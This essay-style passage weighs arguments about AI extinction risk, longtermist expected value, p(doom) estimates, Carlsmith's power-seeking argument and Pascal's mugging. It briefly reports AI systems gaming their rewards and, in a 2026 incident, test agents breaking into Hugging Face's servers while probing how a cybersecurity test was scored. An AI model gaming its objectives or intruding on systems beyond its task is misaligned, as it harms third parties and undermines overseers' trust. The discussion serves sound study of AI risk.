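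Bentham's Bulldog relies on the possibility that safety could last. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, and only a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would destroy us first. The value of preventing a catastrophe now then falls by a factor of 100. An estimate of 10^52 future lives would fall to 10^50, and an estimate of 10^16 would fall to 10^14, so the stakes would still be astronomical. The two percentages are illustrations with no evidence behind them, but figures low enough to make the stakes ordinary would be difficult to defend.

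Supporters of AI safety work also need fewer additional assumptions for the argument than people who work on pandemics. To claim that preventing a pandemic secures a vast future, one has to add the assumption that smarter-than-human AI will arrive and protect us. Supporters of AI safety work already assume that such AI will arrive. The risk from AI also may not recur every century, unlike the risk in the simple model. If people build an AI that reliably does what they want and can prevent others from building a hostile one, later generations need not face the same risk.

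But the guardian would have to keep its goals for as long as the future is supposed to last. It would also need enough power to stop every laboratory on every settled planet, and an AI with that much power and worse goals would be the permanent dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill fear. Because the same power and stable goals could make either a good or a bad outcome permanent, there is more reason to take care over how the first such AI turns out, but less reason to expect later risk to be low whoever wins. Thorstad takes the pessimists' high estimates of risk as given here, while *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses doubts about the AI risk itself.

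### Events that cancel our influence

Thorstad's risk of later extinction is one reason why the effects of an action might not last. The philosopher Christian Tarsney treats the problem more generally in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). He says a project to improve the distant future has to satisfy four conditions: the outcome it aims at must be much better than the alternative, the project must make that outcome more likely, the outcome must last once it has happened, and the alternative would have had to last as well. People often forget the last condition. If another intelligent species would soon have replaced us, preventing our extinction makes less difference than it seems to.

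Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would gain 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, each equal to one year in full health. Work to prevent extinction would raise, by a small amount p, the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. After that, what he calls "exogenous nullifying events" can cancel the donor's influence. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the donor saved. Or, if humanity had died out, a new species might have evolved or aliens might have arrived to take its place. Once either kind of event has happened, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years.

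If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the donor's influence has survived for t years is e^(−rt), which shrinks exponentially. Tarsney sets this against the growth of a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected gain is

p × ∫ (value of Earth + value per star × stars reached by time t) × e^(−rt) dt,

where a settled star is worth a twentieth as much per year as life on Earth today. The number of stars grows with the cube of time, so for a while the value grows faster than the donor's influence fades.

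Thorstad restates the model with catastrophes as the only cancelling events. He reports that the work against extinction does more good than public health if the annual risk is below 0.000135, or about 1.3 per cent per century. That threshold implies a p of about 2 × 10^-14. At the threshold, the expected value per year peaks roughly 22,000 years after settlement begins, when humanity would have reached about a million stars. So the million dollars does as much good as public health only because of people who might live tens of thousands of years from now around other stars.

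Thorstad considers the speed unrealistic because settlers who find a new planet have little reason to leave until it fills up. If filling a planet takes a thousand years and the next star is five light years away, they spread at only 0.5 per cent of the speed of light. The risk then has to be below 0.145 per cent per century. If nobody leaves Earth, the same value of p requires a risk of about one in a million per century, roughly the level required for Bostrom's 10^16 lives.

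The results change again when people allow for uncertainty about the risk, as they should. As long as most of the value comes from settled stars, the value is proportional to 1/r⁴, where r is the annual risk, so dividing the risk by ten multiplies the value by 10,000. Even someone who is almost sure that the annual risk will stay too high for the work to be worthwhile might give a 1 in 33,000 chance to a future in which settlement goes ahead and the risk is only 1 in 100,000 a year. That possibility alone would make spending the million dollars on this work as valuable as spending it on public health. The money would buy a 2 × 10^-14 chance of saving a future that they consider very unlikely.

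This is what Tarsney means when he says the case may depend on "Pascalian" probabilities. He finds the case "looks robust" for anyone who simply maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For someone with less hopeful but still reasonable beliefs about settlement and later risk, the conclusion may rest almost entirely on those probabilities.

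How far Tarsney's finding applies to AI depends mostly on p. Greaves and MacAskill's guess for AI safety is 10^-8 per million dollars, about half a million times larger than Tarsney's 2 × 10^-14, although theirs covers a single century and his covers the next thousand years. Because the value varies with 1/r⁴, where r is the annual risk, a p 10,000 times larger would raise Tarsney's threshold tenfold, from 1.3 to about 13 per cent per century. A donor who believed in a p of that size could expect a fairly dangerous future and still justify giving without relying on improbable futures.

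## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be trusted?

Greaves and MacAskill start from a risk of at least 0.1 per cent when they guess how much good a billion dollars would do. Many people who work on AI would call that far too low, and the figure they quote most often is 10 per cent. That figure is high enough to answer the complaint that the argument depends on a tiny probability, but not the complaint that the probability has no sound basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine announcing an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years. People would want to see the evidence, and a hundred more people saying 80 per cent wouldn't help unless they had evidence.

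### Who gives which number

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe became famous in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that others had said similar things for years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction.

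These estimates are personal judgments. Hinton, quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), calls 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The figures also change as people repeat them. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, but Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) both moved the deadline to 2030, probably because Coxon had written about "the end of the decade". Shortening the period from ten years to four raises the annual risk implied by a 10 per cent estimate from about 1 per cent to 2.6 per cent.

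Researchers have also collected estimates more systematically. The table compares some of them with Hubinger's.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | By 2200 | 30.5% |
| AI researchers, survey of 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5% (median) |
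| AI experts, tournament of 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, same tournament | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Under 5% |

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people. It asked some of them about extinction or disempowerment from future AI in general, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others only about cases where humans fail to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent, although the narrower event cannot be more likely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports second-hand a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more.

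The tournament was the most careful exercise. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters spend months trying to persuade each other, and paid those who succeeded. Few people changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, and three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. The AI systems in the last row belong to a project involving Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters. Their forecast and Hubinger's cannot both be right, because if AI kills everyone by 2036, it will have killed a billion people by 2050.

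The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The disagreement shows that many forecasters are badly wrong, but it doesn't show which ones, so it gives no reason to prefer the lowest estimate.

The forecasts also may not measure the risk that the argument from astronomical stakes needs, which is the risk if no one acts to prevent a catastrophe. Hardly any of these surveys asked for it. A reader of Hanania's article suggests that some optimists expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. If astronomers were certain to deflect any asteroid, the chance that one would kill us would be nearly zero, but only because they kept looking. Likewise, a low forecast that assumes restrictions on AI is no reason to drop them.

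### Gowers's eight million lives

Someone who trusts none of these numbers still has to decide what to do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers faced such a decision in 2026, when Jacob Tsimerman asked him to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Tsimerman had founded the institute after winning a Fields Medal and immediately announcing that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says he agreed to join because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, with the stakes so high, he wanted more people to think seriously about the question.

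Gowers supports the institute with a short calculation. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, this is

8.2 × 10^9 × 0.001 = 8.2 million lives.

He evidently means 0.1 percentage points. Removing a thousandth of a 10 per cent risk would save 820,000 lives.

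The calculation leaves out future generations, so it doesn't depend on humanity settling the galaxy. Gowers also doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1 per cent or 30 per cent. The baseline risk only has to be large enough to reduce by 0.1 percentage points, and even the superforecasters' median estimate is that large.

He gives no evidence for the 0.1 per cent. He introduces it with "if", and reports that Tsimerman himself expects a treaty to slow AI development to help far more than mathematics, especially in the short term. But the institute could still be worth having if it reduced the risk by much less. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per life saved, saving 8.2 million people would cost $41 billion. An institute that spent $10 million would match GiveWell's charities in expected lives saved per dollar if it lowered the risk by about one in four million.

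Gowers also explains why he avoided the subject. He says that in some circles it is not extreme to put the chance that AI kills everyone within five years at 30 per cent. He wondered whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe this estimate and did little about it. For similar reasons he never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, having heard that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. MacAskill warned that people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to find the risk high, but Gowers's account shows that motives can also push estimates down.

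He describes the debate as layers, with the objections people think of first at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and so on. When he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. He now thinks most of the arguments he made then were from the bottom layer. Learning that one's objections have well-known replies is a good reason to investigate further, but a much weaker reason to support expensive restrictions on AI.

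### Numbers without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with such restrictions. They don't mind if people forecast extinction as an academic exercise or use the results in private decisions. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. There are no past cases of AI extinction to count, and they doubt that extinct animals or the industrial revolution are similar enough to help. The second is to combine counting with theory, as astronomers do. Thousands of small asteroids have hit Earth, and physics connects the size of an asteroid to how often one arrives and how much damage it does, so astronomers can estimate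 the chance of an impact bigger than any on record. No comparable theory covers technology and politics. The third is personal judgment. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave, they found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is not a reason to trust their estimates for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

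This goes too far, because the huge numbers come from comparing total scores across all events, most of which have nothing to do with rare risks. It is much quicker to check only the events to which the second forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance. If the true chance of each were one in a million, probably none of 500 independent events would happen, whereas at a true 1 per cent, the chance that none would happen is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. Five hundred forecasts would therefore be enough to detect the exaggeration. The more serious difficulty is that none of them would be about AI extinction, and skill at predicting earthquakes or coups might not carry over.

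Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calls such forecasts "prophecies" because each one depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. But a confident prediction that AI won't kill us also depends on untestable assumptions.

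Their own recommendations have a similar problem. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where their essay appeared, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

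People can often decide without a precise probability. A risk researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus says that the probability of doom matters only in connection with particular decisions. The first step is to find the probability at which a decision would change, and the second is to judge whether the evidence suggests the risk is above or below it. Gowers needs to know only whether the risk is above 0.1 per cent. A government considering a ban on advanced AI would need much better evidence, because a ban could cost trillions of dollars and delay cures for diseases.

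### Would AI seek power?

A good theory of how advanced AI would behave could supply some of the missing justification. The best-known candidate is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AIs with many different goals will try to get it. Joe Carlsmith turned this idea into a six-step argument about the years up to 2070, and in 2021 he gave each step a rough probability, assuming that the earlier steps were true. In this table, an aligned AI is one that pursues the goals people want it to have.

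| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and acts, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned AI seeks power over people in damaging ways | 65% |
| It ends up disempowering practically all of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

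Multiplying the percentages in the table gives about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Each percentage is still a judgment, but critics can use the table to show exactly where they disagree.

David Thorstad disagrees mainly with the third and fourth steps. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he accepts that power would help an AI achieve many goals, but denies that the AI would therefore want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity, as a catastrophe requires. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

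People who expect such an AI usually point to mistakes in training. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these systems were very simple, and that modern language models understand what people mean much better. He told the model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused for sensible moral reasons.

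But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, and judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. These agents were much more capable than the system that collected keys, so the incident makes it harder to believe that badly specified goals stop being a problem as models improve. However, it was very far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

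Others have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open. Suppose that switching an AI off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three others. If you assign four different scores to the four outcomes in every possible order, three quarters of the assignments favour staying on, because the highest score goes to an outcome the AI can reach only if it is left on.

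Thorstad replies by adding a place he calls Dreamland, which the AI can enter but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things such as count sheep. If Dreamland contains 96 outcomes, the highest score is in Dreamland in 96 per cent of cases. So either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an AI will want. Thorstad favours the second conclusion. A person who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her doesn't have that preference merely by chance, and the same might be true of an AI that learned its values from human examples.

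This is a convincing objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. But Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion, not that AI won't seek power. If he persuaded a reader to cut Carlsmith's fourth probability from 65 to 6.5 per cent, the reader's estimate of the total risk would still be about 0.5 per cent.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad thinks that people who predict a catastrophe need a strong argument. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which develops earlier work with Matthew Connolly, the philosopher Price (2023) places that burden on people who dismiss the danger. He reasons that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments already follow this principle when they treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would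 be much worse.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals might fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

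Price points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Managers still had to decide whether to launch, and the best information they had was the judgment of people who understood the machine. This is a good reply to the claim that a probability is useless unless it comes from counting past cases, but it is weaker for AI. The engineers had designed the seals and had found damage to them after earlier flights, whereas nobody has built the kind of AI that could kill everyone. Price acknowledges that expertise was unusually clear-cut in the shuttle's case.

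Price also considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed that it could cause a large enough disaster. He replies that this doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That answers the complaint about tiny probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept the claimed probabilities. Price's better argument is that warnings deserve weight because of the expertise behind them. A mugger has no relevant expertise, while some of the people worried about AI are among its leading researchers.

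In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (also circulated as *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*), the philosopher Chappell (2026) asks whether people who dismiss the danger are confident that the risk is negligible or think we should ignore a risk that isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable. He says that even a 1 per cent chance of soon building technology we might not survive deserves urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they hold neither position, since they think nobody knows the risk. But that answer is hard to use against research, because research is how people learn about the risk.

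### When the reassuring analysis is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a related point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose that a scientific argument shows a disaster to be extremely unlikely. The argument itself may contain a mistake, so the overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

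Physicists might calculate a risk of one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, then the total risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

Even excellent physicists make such mistakes. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* praises the scientists who worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculation and correctly found that it couldn't. But in 1954, a hydrogen bomb test that American scientists expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

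The formula also applies to arguments that the risk is high, but it changes high estimates much less than low ones. Someone who calculates a 10 per cent risk from AI and then decides there is an even chance their reasoning is worthless still has a risk of at least 5 per cent. With the same doubt, an estimate of one in a billion could become anything from almost zero to about 50 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can be used to work out how likely it is to be wrong, so anyone who makes this correction is guessing. Both numbers in the formula's last term are indeed guesses, which is also why accepting the formula doesn't commit anyone to paying Bostrom's mugger. Pascal might be mistaken about the mugger, but that is no reason to think the mugger probably has magic powers. With AI, the people who might be right about the danger include many who build it.

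### Karnofsky's adjustment

Uncertainty can also be a reason to take a large estimate less seriously. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). If someone estimates, mostly by guesswork, that a charity does a thousand times as much good as any other, the guesses are most likely wrong. He proposed combining the estimate with a prior, a view of how much good charities usually do.

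Suppose that the prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose too that the estimate's error has a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best combined guess is then

adjusted value = estimate ÷ (1 + s²).

| Estimate | Error (s) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

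An estimate of 10 that could easily be off by 10 counts for about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 that could easily be off by 100 counts for only 0.01. When the error grows along with the estimate, a larger estimate counts for less. When Karnofsky reposted the GiveWell article on a forum, he said it included a proposed "solution" to Pascal's mugging. The mugger's 10^18 happy days, with an error just as large, would count for about 10^-18.

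The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. Under this prior, the chance that a charity's true value is above 10 is about 1 in 10^23. Under the Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped, it is about 3 per cent. If we use the Cauchy distribution as the prior and keep everything else the same, the estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.89 and the estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to 0.95, so the wilder claim now counts for slightly more. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme choice, and priors between the two still shrink wild claims the most, but nobody knows which prior is right. A reader of *How much do you believe your results* concluded that the answer is "super sensitive" to this choice, and Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) objects that such proposals replace one hard problem with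 another that is no easier.

People who work on existential risk reply that a bell curve is plainly the wrong way to describe how much good different projects do. The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million and ended a disease that was killing some two million people a year. Even if it saved lives for only ten years, it cost $15 per life saved, while GiveWell's charities spend more than 300 times as much. A bell curve whose standard deviation matched what those charities achieve would have ruled this out. They can also say that much of the uncertainty is not the kind Karnofsky has in mind, since astronomers know fairly well how many stars there are. But donors can't learn from astronomy how much a safety project reduces the risk, and Karnofsky's adjustment is most reasonable for that estimate.

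Karnofsky answered that his point doesn't require a normal distribution. *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates* summarises his point as a defence of resisting arguments that both seem intuitively wrong and rest on thin evidence. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, he added that a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one shouldn't count equally just because they produce the same expected value.

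He later changed his mind about AI. In 2016 he made it a priority at Open Philanthropy, which he then led, and in 2021 he argued in a series called *The Most Important Century* that people would more likely than not develop transformative AI before 2100. He has family ties to Anthropic's leaders and joined the company in 2025, so he now has a financial interest in the subject. His change of mind is compatible with the adjustment, which gives a large claim more weight once better evidence has reduced its error. In the table, reducing the error from 100 to 10 makes an estimate of 100 count a hundred times as much.

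### Below one in a million

A sceptic could accept all these doubts and conclude that the risk from AI is too small to bother with, say below one in a million. How sure would the sceptic have to be to justify that conclusion?

Suppose that either Hubinger's 10 per cent is right or there is no risk. To keep the total below one in a million, the sceptic must be more than 99.999 per cent sure that Hubinger is wrong. If we use the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent instead, the sceptic must be more than 99.97 per cent sure that they are wrong. To get one in a million from Carlsmith's six steps, the sceptic must give them an average probability of 10 per cent, where each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps are true. Those steps include the claims that companies will want to build powerful AI if they can, and that the disempowerment of humanity would be a catastrophe.

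One lower estimate comes from a commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, who puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about 10^-7. The commenter starts from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which suggests a risk of 10^-5 per decade, and then lowers the figure further. But advanced technology was absent for almost all of the time those species existed. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the comparison is misleading, and the risk is 1 per cent in that case, the total risk rises to about 10^-5.

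Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator unconnected with the essay on policy, says in Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero", because competition and the cost of data centres will stop any single AI from getting out of control. Yet he expects AI to start improving itself within a year, and gives a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 people will have exchanged every human body for silicon. Competition may well make a takeover less likely, but someone who starts with a probability of zero could never raise it, whatever the evidence.

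Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism doesn't support such confidence. They say we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether to believe 1 per cent or one in a million. If they are right, a sceptic who says one in a million has no better basis for the number than Hubinger has for his.

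## The chance that one action makes the difference

A high risk from AI does not give any one person a high chance of preventing a catastrophe. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that people forget this when they answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing to the size of the risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

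In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a bajillion that he can do it, and he reminds you that the fates of ten bajillion people depend on the coin. You say this sounds like Pascal's mugging. He answers that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50 per cent.

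His answer shouldn't persuade anyone. The coin might land heads anyway, so your wallet changes the outcome only if the stranger is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. The expected number of people you save from hell is

1/2 × 1/bajillion × 10 bajillion = 5.

The baseline risk is high, at one half, so the tiny number comes from the chance that the stranger is honest. If hell were certain without him, the answer would rise only to ten.

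Thornley still thinks that AI safety work escapes the charge. He says that the outcome is undecided, and that any of his readers is at most about four steps of acquaintance from presidents and the heads of AI companies. He argues that readers can therefore influence these people through others. He concludes that a reader's chance of making the difference is far better than one in a bajillion, but he doesn't estimate it.

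This is weak support, because knowing someone doesn't mean you can change their mind. Suppose that each of the four steps has a 1 in 100 chance of working, and that a leader who changes course has a 1 in 100 chance of averting a catastrophe. Your chance is then 10^-10. If all five chances are 1 in 10, it is 10^-5, or 100,000 times higher. Lobbyists who want faster AI development are also only a few steps from the same leaders, and not everyone in these chains can have a large influence on one decision. Thornley gives good reason to think the chance is much higher than the mugger's 10^-16, but doesn't give good reason to pick a particular number.

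### Governments and groups

People who cite the high risk are often talking about what a government should do, which makes their inference much safer. If the risk is 10 per cent and a law has a 1 in 20 chance of averting the catastrophe, the law lowers the risk by half a percentage point. MacAskill, in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), calculates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, based on the value their government puts on a statistical life. A government might fail because it can't control what every other country builds, but a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe is not tiny.

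An individual can answer that many small actions add up. The philosopher Petra Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of cheap defences, each of which will probably fail. To put numbers on it, suppose there are 1,000 interceptors and each has an independent 1 in 200 chance of deflecting the asteroid. Someone who ignores any chance below 1 per cent would refuse to launch each of them. Launching them all would succeed with probability

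1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3 per cent.

A reader of a forum post summarising Kosonen's Global Priorities Institute paper asks why anyone should care about this collective probability, since each person controls only their own choice. If the other 999 interceptors will be launched anyway, yours matters only if they all miss, so launching it adds about 3 in 100,000 to the chance of success. The reader is right about what each person causes, but the collective probability is a problem only for people who ignore small chances. Anyone who gives small chances their full weight would launch a cheap interceptor even for 3 in 100,000, without considering the group.

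Donors who want to be fairly sure that they personally do some good face a related problem. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) argue that this wish can conflict with wanting the best outcome. In a simplified example, Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. The safe one saves two lives but does harm worth a tenth of a life, and the risky one saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky one, exactly one of them will succeed. But each wants to avoid achieving nothing, so both choose the safe project, and together they do good worth 3.8 lives when they could have been certain of saving four. Donors to AI safety can't count on a similar certainty, because there is no guarantee that any of the projects they fund will succeed.

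The same reasoning doesn't justify paying a mugger again and again, because one interceptor can hit when another misses, whereas a mugger's promises all fail together. If he has no magic powers, every payment is useless, so a thousand payments still have only a 10^-16 chance of achieving anything. If you paid a thousand different muggers with independent chances of 10^-16, the chance that at least one was honest would be about 10^-13. You would need about 10^16 muggers, over a million for every person alive, to raise it to 63 per cent. In fact, their chances wouldn't be independent either, since all their promises depend on magic being real.

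AI safety work falls somewhere in between. Perhaps nobody can control smarter-than-human AI, or perhaps it will turn out well whatever anyone does. In either case, no contribution makes a difference. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that neither is true, and that the whole field's effort would then have an even chance of deciding the outcome. The field's overall chance of making the difference is 10 per cent, and no amount of extra work could raise it above 20 per cent. So an individual who says that small contributions add up still needs evidence that the field has a fair chance of deciding the outcome.

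### Pilots, inspectors and voters

People routinely take precautions that will almost certainly make no difference. In *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, Gregory Lewis notes that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and that an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots nevertheless practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. If the plan removes a tenth of the risk, it saves the aircraft on at most one flight in ten million. With 150 people on board, and $10 million as the value of preventing a death, the plan is worth up to

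10^-7 × 150 × $10 million = $150,

which easily justifies a few minutes of the crew's time.

Building codes work in much the same way. Lewis suggests that perhaps one structure in a million collapses each year. An inspection that removed a tenth of that risk for 50 years would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing a collapse. He points out that engineers design buildings and aircraft so that no single person's mistake leads to disaster, so no single person's care is likely to prevent one either. Yet people admire a conscientious inspector and don't think she has fallen for Pascal's mugging.

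Voting involves even smaller chances. In an election with n voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is roughly k/n, and Lewis cites estimates of k between 1 and 10. The value of k depends on the expected margin and the typical polling error. If pollsters expect a 50–50 split and their typical error is four percentage points, k is about 10. If they expect 60–40 with a typical error of three points, k falls to about 0.05. With 100 million voters, the chance is one in ten million in the first case and about one in two billion in the second.

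A vote in the close race can still be worth casting for other people's sake. If the better party would do $100 more good for each of 300 million people, the total benefit would be $30 billion. A vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the race would then do $3,000 of good on average.

Lewis treats chances below one in a million as Pascalian, but he admits that this limit may be too strict, because the chance that one vote decides a big election is lower than that, and because any sensible precaution can be divided into parts small enough to ignore. By his rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking adds about 8 in a million to the risk of serious injury, but someone who did so every day for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance of being seriously hurt.

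Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander, compares the mugger to a charity that works to prevent human extinction. The mugger asks for five dollars to save 10^(10^(10^10)) lives in another dimension. The charity asks for the same amount and concedes that your donation is very unlikely to make the difference. But it argues that the chance is surely better than 1 in 10^40, so with 10^40 lives at stake (a number Kokotajlo made up), five dollars saves at least one life in expectation. The question is whether you should refuse both.

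Kokotajlo thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion, and just as naive to say the charity's supporters are victims of a Pascal's mugging. He argues that projects like the charity's "shelter within the herd of ordinary behaviors", because a rule strict enough to exclude them would probably also exclude voting, seat belts and safer nuclear reactors.

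A project can be defended by comparison with voting and ordinary precautions only if its chance of making the difference is similar to theirs. A rule that ignored chances below one in a trillion trillion would reject the charity's 10^-40 but would not affect voters. So whether the comparison defends work on AI safety depends on the actual chance that the work makes the difference.

### From a billion dollars to one donation

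Greaves and MacAskill offer the most useful starting point, their guess that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by at least 10^-5. Dividing in proportion, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by 10^-10, or one in ten billion. (When they return to this sum later in the paper, they write $10 billion by mistake, but their answer fits only $1 billion.)

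The division assumes that each dollar does as much as the average dollar in the billion. This can hold even for a gift too small to pay for a researcher. If a charity hires one more researcher for every $200,000 it receives, a gift of $10,000 has about a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a hire that would otherwise not have happened, so on average it adds a twentieth of a researcher. Greaves and MacAskill add that the first dollars probably do more than the last, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first. The division also assumes that the gift doesn't lead another donor to give less, and that the work itself does no harm.

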